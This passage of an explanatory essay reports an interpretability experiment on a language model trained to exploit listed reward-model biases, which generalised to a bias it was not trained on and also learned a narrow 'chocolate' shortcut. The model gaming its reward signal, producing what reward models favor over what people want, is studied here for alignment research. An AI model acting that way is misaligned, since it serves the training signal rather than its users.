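One of Lindsey and colleagues' experiments comes closer, because it concerns habits that a model acquired in fine-tuning. Another team had taught a model about a list of supposed biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate and for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. They then used SFT and RL to train it to act on some of these biases, including the one about chocolate but not the one about poems. The model still added the extra verse about 85% of the time. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features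 that represented biases in reward models, the probability that it would begin such a verse fell from about 48% to 12%. The model had learned a general rule of producing what it had been taught that reward models favor, and it applied the rule to a bias it had not been trained to act on.

The same model answered "Chocolate" when asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup. The general rule played only a small part in this answer, although suppressing the general features changed it to "vegetables". Stronger connections ran directly from features for recipes to the word "chocolate", which suggests that fine-tuning had also taught the model a narrow shortcut for the case it was trained on. But the model was trained on this behaviour with both demonstrations and rewards, so the experiment can't separate their effects. That would require tracing two copies of one model, one trained only on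 demonstrations and the other only on rewards.
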